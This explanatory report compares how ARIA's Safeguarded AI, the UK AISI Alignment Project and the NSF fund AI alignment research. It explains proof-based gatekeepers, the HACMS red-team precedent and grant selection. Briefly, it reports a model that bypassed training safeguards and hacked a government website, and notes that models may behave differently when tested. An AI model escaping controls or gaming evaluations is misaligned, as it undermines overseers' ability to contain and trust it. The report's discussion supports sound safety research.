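# Government funding of AI alignment research through focused programmes and broad open calls

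## What governments are choosing between

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and not act harmfully, including when the systems are very capable. AI companies, universities and non-profit groups do most of it, and governments now pay for some of it. Three public programmes are far enough along to compare: Safeguarded AI, run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA); the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); and Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They differ in how they spend a limited budget in a young field. A funder can spend most of its budget on one line of research, or it can invite proposals on many and fund the best.

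In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, as AFP reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is an example of the failures at issue. It differs from a criminal using an AI tool to attack a victim because the model got past controls on its own training.

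*The Alignment Project*, a notice from the AI Security Institute on the UK government's grants website, lists two priority questions that fit the case well. The first is how to stop an AI system from carrying out a dangerous action even when it attempts one. For the Australian website, that would have meant a barrier that held. The second is how to design a system that does not attempt such an action, which would have meant a model with no tendency to break out, however weak the barrier.

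### Why a government pays when companies already do

AI companies have good reasons to do alignment research themselves, because a model that ignores instructions is a bad product. They also have the models, the computers and many of the researchers. So we can't decide who should pay for the research from the importance of the problem alone.

The usual economic argument for public money is that a company which publishes a useful method bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit. Some of the harm from a failure also falls on people who never bought the product. By this argument, companies will do some alignment research, but less than the public would want. When the Alignment Project opened in July 2025, Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's *AI Security Institute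 launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, but he did not estimate what level of resources would be enough.

The need for independent research is a separate argument, and at least one company publicly accepts it. OpenAI put £5.6m into the Alignment Project in February 2026. In the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said that no organisation working in isolation would solve the hardest problems, and that the field needs independent teams testing different assumptions. Her quotation is weak evidence of the company's view, and the funding is somewhat stronger evidence, though the sum is small for a company of OpenAI's size. In the same release, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave an economic reason. He called trust one of the biggest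 barriers to AI adoption, and he expects alignment research to lower that barrier.

None of this shows that the outside funder has to be a government. In Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the head of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, agrees that one would not necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. But he sees guardrails for AI as a natural job for philanthropy, because government will not move as fast. Resolution, a new non-profit for alignment research, has $108m from Coefficient Giving and could receive another $52m, depending on its hiring and need for computing power, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. If all of it arrives, the grant will exceed the two British programmes combined. Resolution said when it introduced itself that some of its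 founders, including Irving, come from AISI, whose alignment team ran the Alignment Project.

The public programmes also include private money. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, and NSF ran its programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and a sister foundation, Good Ventures. "Government funding" here means that a public body runs the fund, even if some of the money is private.

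### The three public bodies

ARIA is a public body for high-risk research that works at arm's length from ministers. It legally came into existence in January 2023, according to the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) from DSIT, the UK's science department. Under the UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (2022), a Secretary of State appoints ARIA's chair and may give it grants, and Parliament receives its annual report and audited accounts. The Act also lets ARIA give particular weight to work that carries a high risk of failure. The headline sum in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is £59m.

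The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of DSIT, so it answers to that department's ministers. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The headline sum for the Alignment Project is £27m.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency for basic research, announced $10.9m for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

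These sums measure different things. *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis Nora Ammann published in May 2026 as the programme's director, dates the programme from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, so ARIA's £59m has to last more than three years. AISI's figure covers one round of grants and includes the companies' contributions, while NSF's comes from a single announcement.

The programmes also differ in subject. NSF asked for research on keeping systems robust to extreme events and monitoring them for anomalous behaviour, which includes much that specialists would not call alignment. ARIA now focuses on tools that let AI agents prove that software and other critical systems are correct. Its original, larger aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a mathematical check.

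One of the three bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is about to have more to spend. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes a further £120m for AISI, which gives its funding as £66m a year. The Treasury says the new money will support testing, research and technical standards, but doesn't specify a share for outside alignment grants.

### Agendas, and two ways to fund them

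An agenda is a line of research with its own theory of how to make AI safe, and several teams may share one. Alignment research has many agendas and no agreed test for choosing between them. Three examples show how much they can differ.

Researchers pursuing the "guaranteed safe AI" agenda want people to use an AI system's output only when it comes with a checkable proof that the output meets a safety specification, given a model of the world. ARIA's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check another system's actions against such a specification before they took effect.

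Interpretability researchers try to work out, from the numbers inside a trained model, what it represents and what it is about to do. They hope to find signs of a plan to deceive or to break out, even when the model's answers look harmless.

Some researchers study how to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, because they worry that people will soon be unable to check a very capable model's output without help. They have AI systems criticise or monitor one another, so that a human judge has a smaller question to settle.

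Each of these agendas can fail for a different reason. A proof is only as good as the specification and world model it relies on, and Ammann expects those to become what people most need to audit. Interpretability depends on whether anyone can read a model's internals reliably enough. Oversight by AI needs an overseer that is trustworthy, or at least one that does not make the same mistakes as the system it watches. A discovery that shows one agenda won't work may not affect the others, so a funder might want to support more than one.

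Researchers had also given the agendas unequal attention. In its original description of the programme, ARIA observed that very little research had gone into quantitative safety guarantees, because people considered them impossible or impractical. A funder may see this as a neglected opportunity or as a sign that people who had examined the problem judged it not worth pursuing.

A *focused programme* funds only projects that serve one stated agenda. In Safeguarded AI, for example, a Programme Director (the person at ARIA who writes a programme's thesis and chooses its projects) sets the agenda before anyone applies. A *broad open call* is a fund that invites proposals on many agendas and selects from those it receives. The Alignment Project and NSF's programme both work this way, though they differ in who chooses the projects.

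Focused programmes and broad calls both involve competition. ARIA, which runs focused programmes, also publishes calls for proposals, and in 2026 it invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them. Applicants to a focused programme compete over how best to serve its agenda and cannot win by arguing that the agenda is wrong. Applicants to a broad call can, in effect, win with that argument by proposing a different agenda.

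A broad call still has limits. AISI set priority questions, and it could fund only what somebody thought to propose. It tried to widen the field by welcoming applicants who were just beginning to explore the subject. A focused programme can commission the research that nobody has proposed.

### Concentration across agendas and across teams

People who argue about whether to "concentrate" research money often mean two things by the word. They may mean concentration across agendas, which is the share of a budget that goes to a few agendas, or concentration across teams, which is the share that goes to a few recipients.

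A fund with £10m could give £250,000 each to forty university groups that all work on interpretability. This would spread the money widely across teams but commit all of it to one agenda, so if interpretability turned out to be a dead end, all forty groups would fail. The fund could instead give the £10m to one institute that divides it equally among five agendas. The failure of one agenda would then affect only a fifth of the money, but a bad director might ruin the whole programme.

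A focused programme can have many recipients, and a broad call could in principle give most of its money to a few large laboratories. Safeguarded AI, a focused programme, came close to also concentrating its money on few recipients. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) planned to give £18m to a single winner for the programme's machine-learning work, but it dropped the plan later that year.

The distinction also affects how to interpret evidence. A finding that large laboratories produce fewer discoveries per pound than small ones would be a reason to spread money across teams, but it would not directly show whether those teams should all work on the same idea.

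### Why the choice turns on returns

An agenda has diminishing returns when each further pound achieves less than the one before. This is to be expected when the work consists of separate projects, because a sensible funder pays for the most promising ones first. An agenda has increasing returns when the next pound achieves more than the last, often because the work produces nothing useful until spending reaches some threshold.

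ARIA's toolkit for mathematical assurance plausibly has increasing returns. In Ammann's plan it needs a mathematical language that can describe real systems, software that can store and check very large proofs, and an interface through which people can inspect what the proofs assume. Many real systems can't be reasoned about with proofs until the language exists, and users have little reason to trust the result if they can't inspect its assumptions. Two-thirds of the toolkit could therefore be worth much less than two-thirds of the value of the whole. It could also be worth more than two-thirds, since a better proof checker might find users even if the rest is never built. Which is true depends on the technology, and a funder has to guess in advance.

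If returns diminish on every research agenda, a funder that has put all its money into one can usually achieve more by moving some of it to another reasonable agenda, where the first million achieves much more than the last million spent on the original one. But if agendas need a minimum amount of funding before they produce results, concentrating the money is better, because a fund that divides its budget evenly among ten agendas may leave all ten below that minimum.

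Not knowing which research agenda is right is not enough reason, on its own, to spread funding across several. If two agendas are equally promising and every pound does the same amount of good in either, a funder who backs one can expect as much progress, on average, as a funder who splits the money. Splitting makes both complete failure and complete success less likely, which a government may care about for its own sake. It may also value a small stake in several agendas because it can learn from them and shift its money later. The most obvious reason that spreading would increase average progress is diminishing returns, which means that each extra pound spent on an agenda does less good than the one before.

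Both patterns can hold for the same agenda as it grows, with returns rising until the essential pieces exist and falling afterwards. A funder needs to know where its money would fall in that progression, which depends on what every other funder spends as well as on its own budget. If a government adds £10m to an agenda that Resolution already funds generously, the money may go to weaker projects than those already funded. The same £10m could be another agenda's first serious funding and might still be too little to produce the essential pieces.

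## ARIA's Safeguarded AI and the case for a focused programme

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59m for an agenda that few people were working on. David Dalrymple, then its Programme Director, wrote the programme's thesis. He wanted to show that an AI system with a mathematical guarantee of safety could beat existing methods in at least one demanding setting, such as an electricity grid. He hoped that, if this worked, the people racing to build powerful AI would agree to let it act on the world only with such guarantees.

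To back this programme, a funder had to believe both that guaranteed safe AI can work and that the agenda needs one large, coordinated fund. Someone could believe one without the other. For example, a researcher who thinks proofs are the best hope for safe AI might still prefer that twenty independent groups pursue them.

### What testing leaves open

AI companies check their models mainly by testing them. Evaluators ask a model a fixed set of questions and estimate how often it gives an unsafe answer, or they ask a "red team" of skilled users to provoke the worst answers they can. In ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple objected that testing can prove a model has a problem, but passing the tests gives little confidence about untested prompts. Users also link models to other software and to copies of themselves, which creates far more situations than evaluators can sample.

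*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. It also cites ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. The paper is a full defence of the agenda but not an independent one, since its seventeen authors include Dalrymple, Ammann and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who became the programme's scientific director.

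Dalrymple wanted a statement that, for every starting condition C in a defined set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most some small number p. The set can be infinite (such as every combination of weather, demand and equipment faults that a grid might face), so establishing the statement requires a proof, because nobody can test every case.

### How a guarantee would work on an electricity grid

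ARIA named grid balancing, which means matching electricity supply to demand from moment to moment, as a candidate for the demonstration. Suppose an AI controller decides every five minutes how much power each station and battery should deliver. The intervals and limits in this example are illustrative, but the steps follow the thesis and the 2024 paper.

Engineers begin with a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the grid responds to the controller's instructions. It covers power stations, lines, batteries, weather and demand, in as much detail as safety requires. It also has to represent what the engineers don't know. They have years of data on evening demand, so the model can give demand a probability distribution. They may have no sound basis for estimating the probability that a saboteur cuts a line, so the model lists that event only as possible, and any proof has to hold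 whether or not it happens. AI systems would draft much of the model, and human experts would review every change, much as programmers review one another's code.

The *safety specification* comes next. It defines an acceptable outcome and how often the system may miss it. For the grid, it might require the chance of any line overloading to be below 1 in 10,000. This is a claim about what happens on the grid, so stating it precisely requires a world model.

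A *verifier* then works out whether the controller meets the specification in that model. In the strongest case it produces a *proof certificate*, a record of the reasoning in a form that a simple program can check. Dalrymple listed several kinds, and one of them works roughly like a danger score. Let B(x) be a number attached to each state x of the grid, with these properties:

- B(x) is never negative.
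- B(x) is at least 1 in any state where a line has overloaded.
- Short of an overload, the expected value of B after the controller's next instruction is never higher than its value now.

The chance of ever reaching an overload from a starting state x₀ is therefore at most B(x₀). A score that does not increase on average has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of rising from 0.0001 to 1. So if the grid's score this morning is 0.0001 or less, the controller is within its limit.

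Finding a function B that works for a real grid could be extremely hard, but checking a proof about it is much easier, which is a large part of the agenda's appeal. A very capable AI system can do the search without anyone having to trust it, because a wrong proof will fail the check. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write the checker in a few hundred lines of code. Dalrymple planned to limit the AI systems that help write world models to roughly human level so that people could follow their work, but the system that searches for controllers and proofs could be far more capable than any person.

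The *gatekeeper* combines these pieces. In one version, the whole controller is certified before anyone switches it on. In another, the gatekeeper checks the controller continuously while it runs. Before each five-minute instruction takes effect, the gatekeeper has to confirm that a simpler backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the check on the previous instruction has already shown that it can make the grid safe. The main controller can then be as opaque as today's neural networks. The system also has to compare live measurements with the world model, because a certificate gives little assurance once thousands of new rooftop solar panels have changed the grid it describes.

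### The HACMS precedent

At the launch, Dalrymple compared his plan with High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to TNW's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024), HACMS created an "unhackable" quadcopter and proved that formal verification can create bug-free software. The actual result was impressive but narrower than this description suggests.

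Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), two of whom worked at DARPA, give the fullest account in *The HACMS program*. The programme began by giving a professional red team six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the aircraft themselves.

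Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it was memory-safe, which rules out a large class of common attacks. They also proved that it discarded any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. After sixteen months, the red team had another six weeks to attack it, again with full access to the code, and failed to break in. One DARPA security expert called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

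The second phase was a harder test. The quadcopter now had two processors, one for flight control and one for communications and flight plans. The team divided the second processor's software into compartments, with the verified, security-critical software in one and an ordinary, unverified camera application in another. They used seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that it keeps such compartments apart. The researchers gave the attackers full control of the camera's compartment and let them attack from there during flight. The attackers destroyed the camera application but could not disturb the flight. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, passed the same kind of security test, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

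Fisher and colleagues had excluded physical attacks, assumed the hardware was correct, and accepted that jamming could block messages. So the vehicles resisted remote attacks on their software, under conditions the researchers had stated in advance.

For Safeguarded AI, the most encouraging part is that the team contained the camera software without ever verifying it. In the third phase, they added a verified monitor that overrides everything else to keep the aircraft inside a set area. This is close to a small-scale gatekeeper, with a small piece of trusted code holding an untrusted component to a simple specification about the physical world.

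DARPA's HACMS programme differed greatly from Safeguarded AI, though. An operating-system core's behaviour is specified by its code, and the seL4 core has only about 10,000 lines. But its designers needed two person-years to write it and eleven more to prove it correct, with about 480,000 lines of proof. DARPA also started from a stronger position, because seL4 and CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, already existed. Fisher and colleagues call them crucial to the decision to fund HACMS. ARIA had to fund the invention of the language its proofs would be written in.

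CompCert also shows what a proof can and can't guarantee. In 2011 John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, and his team reported 325 bugs in C compilers after testing them with random programs. CompCert had bugs too, in a part that the proof didn't cover and in the model of the hardware that the proof relied on. In the part that the proof did cover, the team found none of the errors that they had found in every other compiler.

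### Where a guarantee could fail

For a compiler, the assumptions are about a programming language and a processor. For a grid, they are about weather, machines and people, and for a general-purpose AI assistant, they could be about nearly anything. This breadth is the main technical worry about guaranteed safe AI. The computer scientist Richard Sutton raised an earlier version of it in 2019, when he argued that researchers should not build their own simple pictures of the world into AI because the world is endlessly complex. Dalrymple quoted him in ARIA's thesis and agreed. He proposed designing only a common language for world models and leaving their content to AI systems working under human experts. This deals with Sutton's point, but it creates a great deal of auditing, because people would have to check models that may be too complicated for people to have written.

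Dalrymple and colleagues also respond to the stronger claim that the world is too chaotic to model well enough even in principle. Their first answer is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably stays safe for n steps in the model will stay safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The grid has 288 five-minute steps in a day. If ε is 1 in 10,000, this formula gives a guarantee of about 97% for one day and practically zero for a year. The grid might still run all year without failing, but the proof would no longer rule out a failure. To keep the daily risk from model error under 1 in 10,000, ε would have to be about 1 in 3 million. The method makes uncertainty explicit, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak for anyone to rely on.

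Their second answer is that an AI system able to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a guarantee has to exclude every failure, which takes a better model than a hostile system needs for one plan to succeed. The hostile system could also use a model that people can't read.

Supporters of Safeguarded AI have a stronger argument when they point out that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires writing them down. Testers assume that the cases they sample resemble the ones users will meet, and often cannot tell when this stops being true. Engineers with an explicit model can monitor whether its assumptions still hold.

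Human behaviour is the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of it that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a set of things that people might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Too wide a set would rule out every useful controller, but somebody will eventually do something outside a set that is too narrow.

The approach also depends on who writes the specification and whether they can write down what they mean. One example in the thesis limits the chance that someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. A very bad controller could meet this specification on an electricity grid. If a grid controller does nothing, the lights go out, so almost anyone harmed in a blackout under a careless controller would also have been harmed with no control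 at all. An engineer would spot this and compare the AI with the existing control system instead. In a less familiar setting, people might miss the flaw, and a powerful optimiser tends to find such gaps.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is a vague concept and that measurable stand-ins for it tend to fail once a system optimises for them. But they argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal objective, and that AI systems could help by criticising draft specifications or finding cases where two drafts disagree. They would also start with easier tasks, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. They want society to set the acceptable level of risk, ideally through collective deliberation. This is more an aspiration than a method, and ARIA set aside part of the programme's budget for research on how to do it.

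The labour of writing proofs was also once a strong objection, as the figures for seL4 suggest. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over most of that work, and this objection has probably weakened the most over time.

The agenda looks most plausible for narrow, well-understood systems and least plausible for a general-purpose assistant talking to millions of people. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write safety specifications, and ARIA looked for applications where scientists already understood the subject and small errors would not make the predictions useless. A successful grid controller would have been real evidence that the approach works for narrow systems, but rather weak evidence that it works for general-purpose assistants.

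### Five areas that had to fit together

ARIA divided the work into areas and published a separate call for each. The funding amounts and numbers of recipients below are what ARIA planned when it published each call.

| Area | What it was for | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | A mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 10 to 16 awards |
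| Platform | Software and interfaces that put the language to use | £14.2m | 3 to 6 teams |
| Social and institutional questions | How groups of people should set acceptable risks and govern the technology | £3.4m for the first phase | 2 to 6 teams |
| Machine learning, phase 1 | Plans for an organisation to host the research | £1m | Up to 5 teams |
| Machine learning, phase 2 | AI systems that draft models, search for proofs and train controllers | £18m | 1 non-profit body |
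| Applications, phase 1 | Requirements and early models from particular industries | £5.4m | About 10 teams |
| Applications, phase 2 | Working products or pilots | £8.4m | 2 to 4 groups |

These sums total £53.9m, though the theory figure covers only one year. ARIA eventually listed 22 theory projects, in subjects from probability to category theory (the mathematics of how structures combine). So the early, mathematical part of the programme was always spread across many teams. The exception was the single £18m award, which was almost a third of the whole budget.

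ARIA wanted one recipient more for security than for economies of scale. A method for training AI systems to meet any specification would work for harmful specifications too. Dalrymple therefore wanted the work done in secret, with strict non-disclosure agreements and most inventions kept as trade secrets. The first-phase teams, with one or two full-time staff each, got three and a half months to design a suitable organisation, and ARIA warned that it might fund none of them.

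The second-phase call barred companies and universities from hosting the research directly, because ARIA did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Instead, they could set up a separate non-profit in the UK. Applicants also had to show at least £3.6m in conditional commitments from other funders. This was a lot to ask of an organisation that might be new, for an award covering two years of work. ARIA cancelled the area in November 2025, before making the award.

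The areas depended on one another. The theorists had to define the language before the platform teams could implement it. The machine-learning organisation needed the platform to check its proofs, and the platform teams needed that organisation to tell them what to build. Under the schedule ARIA gave applicants, the machine-learning organisation would approve the platform's requirements in May 2026, and the theorists would hand over the full language that September. The platform would be finished in August or September 2027, and the applications teams had until the end of that year to deliver products or pilots.

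That left them about four months with the finished tools. They could begin earlier with prototypes, and ARIA had some of them start by writing models by hand so that the tool builders would learn early what a power company or a hospital needed. ARIA had brought the applications call forward for this reason, after outsiders commented on the first version of the thesis. The schedule was still tight, because the work depended on first solving open problems in mathematics.

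The platform projects would run for 27 to 30 months, but ARIA scheduled a "go/no-go" decision after the first twelve, when it could stop funding them if the work looked unpromising. This option mattered because the platform took nearly a quarter of the budget.

### Why one fund should pay for all of it

The main argument for concentration is increasing returns, meaning that the pieces are worth little without one another. Dalrymple made a weaker claim in ARIA's thesis, where he wrote that success in any one of the programme's three main demonstrations (the tools, the machine learning or the applications) would be valuable, and that success in all three would show a path to safe, transformative AI. The history of seL4 supports this weaker claim, since seL4 was useful before anybody built a secure helicopter around it. It seems that some of the parts would have value alone, but that only the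 complete set could do what Dalrymple most wanted.

The shared language makes a better case for a single coordinator. Scientists model the world in many incompatible ways, and the thesis lists many of them, including differential equations, Markov chains and several kinds of probabilistic program. Dalrymple wanted one language general enough to express all of these, so that a model of an epidemic could feed into a model of the power grid when a lockdown changes demand. Twenty-two theory projects with independent grants would each have good reason to publish a separate language. ARIA planned to judge its theorists largely by how much they built on one another's work, to let them change problems every few months, and to bring teams together each quarter to agree on formats. A funder that only picks the best proposals and waits for results can't easily do this. The argument applies to the language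 and the platform, but it is much weaker for the applications, where separate teams could compete once the tools existed.

It also matters whether anyone else would have funded the work. Companies had little reason to fund an agenda that most people thought impractical, particularly as Dalrymple wanted the language and platform to be open-source so that rivals and governments could check certificates from one another's systems. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* describes the agency's role as fundamental research that could open new approaches to safety in three to ten years, and contrasts this with AISI's more immediate work for policymakers. It is therefore plausible that the open tools would have gone unfunded, but less plausible that the whole programme would have. ARIA invited leading AI companies to set up non-profits for the machine-learning work and expected outside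 money for it, so it evidently thought that some private demand existed.

Dalrymple's most ambitious argument was about winning agreement, and he gave it a mathematical form. Two rivals each choose between safe designs, which act only with guarantees, and mainstream AI. He assumed that mainstream AI ends in catastrophe half the time and safe designs 0.6% of the time. He also assumed that a side choosing safety against a mainstream rival has a 5% chance of winning the race. After a successful programme, by his estimate, safe designs would deliver about 17% of the economic benefit of unconstrained AI for ten years, after which the danger would have passed and the restrictions could end. The payoffs to one side, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and winning with mainstream AI that turns out well is 1, are then:

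| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each side does better by matching its rival. Holding back scores 0.66 against 0.51 for racing if the rival holds back, but only 0.08 against 0.28 if the rival races. It is therefore stable for both sides to hold back or for both to race, and what each does depends on what it expects of the other. A public demonstration could be worth far more than the electricity it saves, because it could persuade both sides at once that the safe route is practical and that the other side knows it. A half-finished gatekeeper would persuade nobody, which is the best reason for a funder who accepts the model to pay for the whole chain.

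However, the model is sensitive to the assumed chance of catastrophe. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident estimate, so it reflects ignorance rather than a finding. If the chance is below about a third and his other numbers are unchanged, racing is the better choice even against a rival who holds back, and the agreement no longer holds. A working grid controller could show that safe designs are useful and available soon, but it would provide no evidence about how dangerous the alternative is. Governments and companies would have to be convinced of that danger in some other way.

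## The UK Alignment Project and the case for a broad call

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15m for researchers who could help with either of its two priority questions: how to contain dangerous AI systems and how to build safe ones. It had no thesis about how to make AI safe. Less than seven months later, it announced grants for 60 projects, whose leaders included economists, statisticians and a theoretical physicist.

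The rationale for this design is that some of the best ideas about alignment may come from people whom no Programme Director would think to ask. An open call can find these people, provided they apply and reviewers can recognise a good idea from an unfamiliar field.

### From a short statement to a grant

UK AISI's *How to apply* invited universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams from anywhere in the world, subject to financial and legal checks. Project leaders needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the money, which ruled out most PhD students as leaders, although they could still work on a project. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) offered to find host organisations for independent researchers. Companies could expect venture capital in exchange for a stake in the business, instead of a grant.

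The first-stage application was short. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* mainly requires a problem statement of at most 500 words explaining what applicants want to solve, why it matters, how they would do it and what is new about their approach. Applicants could add up to 500 words on deliverables and dates and 200 on the budget, and they listed up to five earlier pieces of work. A cryptographer with a half-formed idea could write this in a few days, whereas ARIA's machine-learning applicants had to plan an entire organisation.

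AISI then required every proposal to pass five criteria. A proposal had to be relevant to the fund's two questions, feasible in the time and budget, and more than an incremental improvement on existing work. It also had to promise usable results and come from a team able to deliver them. Feasibility and innovation are hard to combine, because the newer an idea is, the harder it is to write a convincing plan for it. If AISI had added up scores instead, a high score for innovation could have offset a weak plan. Requiring a pass on every criterion made that harder, although AISI also told applicants that it would judge their statements "holistically", so reviewers probably had some discretion.

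AISI assigned each shortlisted team a Research Sponsor, an expert who helped it write the full proposal over about four weeks. The sponsor could narrow the scope, criticise the methods, point out risks and help fit the budget to the work. This may be the fund's most useful feature for people new to alignment. For example, an economist who understands incentives but knows little about neural networks gets a month with someone who can say which parts of the idea make sense.

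A sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. AISI therefore kept sponsors off the final assessment panel, which made recommendations to a selection board. The other funders in the coalition could also score proposals by their own criteria.

Successful teams receive payment monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases AISI will consider one advance payment. Payment in arrears limits what the fund can lose on a project that stalls, but it requires recipients to pay salaries first and recover the cost later. A university can do this easily, but a three-person non-profit may struggle, so the rule somewhat favours the established institutions that already find it easiest to get grants.

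Recipients could also ask for computing power. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports an offer of £5m in Amazon cloud credits, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* also mentions computing resources from Anthropic. A mathematician with a theory about how models learn often can't test it on a large model using only a university's computers. The credits made some of those tests affordable, and AISI would consider providing dedicated hardware for projects that needed it for security or safety.

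Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September, to apply, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later. Full proposals were due on 15 October, and decisions were due in November. AISI recommended that projects last between six months and two years, or four to six months if it was funding them directly. The short deadlines suited a subject that changes quickly, but they were hard on anyone who still had to hire staff. AISI agreed to let teams include recruitment time in their plans.

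### Eight hundred applications and sixty grants

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The rates in this table use 800 as the total, so the true rates for the first stage and the whole process are slightly lower.

| Stage | Proposals | Share of previous stage | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|---|
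| First application | 800+ | | 100% |
| Shortlist | 101 | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Grant | 60 | 59.4% | 7.5% |

Seven out of eight applicants were rejected at the first stage on the basis of a short statement, while three in five of those shortlisted won a grant. AISI had the Research Sponsors review the first-stage statements, so the independent panel chose only among proposals that sponsors had already picked and then helped to improve. The panel was separate from the sponsors, but this separation protected only the second, less selective stage.

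The timetable also gave reviewers only one week for the harder stage. If every applicant had used the full word limits, 800 applications would have come to nearly a million words. Several people reading quickly can probably remove proposals that are off the subject or obviously weak, but they are less likely to pick out a strange proposal from an unfamiliar discipline, which is the kind a broad call is meant to find.

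The drop from 42 countries to 8 is weak evidence of narrow selection. At the average success rate, a country that sent three applications had about a one in five chance of winning anything. If most applications came from a few countries with large research universities, many of the others would have won nothing even if the judging was fair. The UK government reported how many countries won awards but not each country's success rate, which would be a much better test.

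### How £15m became £27m

The fund's first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British research. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it also announced another £12m and six new partners: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6m, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the £27m total. AISI did not say how much any other partner contributed, so readers cannot tell from the announcement how much of the rest came from taxpayers.

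If the whole £27m went to the 60 projects, the average was £450,000, or less in cash if the total includes cloud credits. At that average, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 projects, so the new partners may have nearly doubled the number. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly says that its grant will increase the number of already vetted projects the fund can support in the current round, without influencing how AISI selects them.

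A broad call can more easily use money that arrives late. AISI had a queue of proposals that experts had already reviewed, so a late donor could fund the next ones. A focused programme could use an unexpected £5.6m only if its plan had a suitable gap. If the reviewers ranked the proposals well, those further down the queue should be less valuable, but the decline may have been gradual because only 7.5% of applicants won funding.

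ARIA was also an original backer of the Alignment Project, whose applicants could propose work on something other than guaranteed safe AI. A government can split its budget between focused programmes and broad calls, and Britain ran both at the same time.

### Projects from different disciplines

AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory (the mathematics of what a system can learn from data), economics, cognitive science and other fields. OpenAI also lists computational complexity (the study of how much computing a problem needs), game theory, information theory and cryptography.

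LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is using its grant to develop "Scientist AI", which is meant to understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Most language models learn by imitating text that people wrote, including people who were mistaken, lying or trying to get their way. LawZero wants its model to keep track of where each statement came from and how far to trust it. If a forum post claims that a vaccine causes an illness, the model should learn that somebody made the claim and judge separately whether it is true.

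Scientist AI also has two parts, one that proposes hypotheses and one that checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals. This resembles the division of work in ARIA's original plan, except that LawZero's checker is a trained model rather than a short program. It can therefore assess claims that nobody knows how to formalise, but it is much harder to trust. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and AISI's rules required reviewers to take account of conflicts of interest.

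The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of rules that get people with private information to behave in a desired way. A sealed-bid auction is the standard example. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, bidders can do no better than to bid what the object is worth to them, so the seller gets honest bids without knowing whether the bidders are honest.

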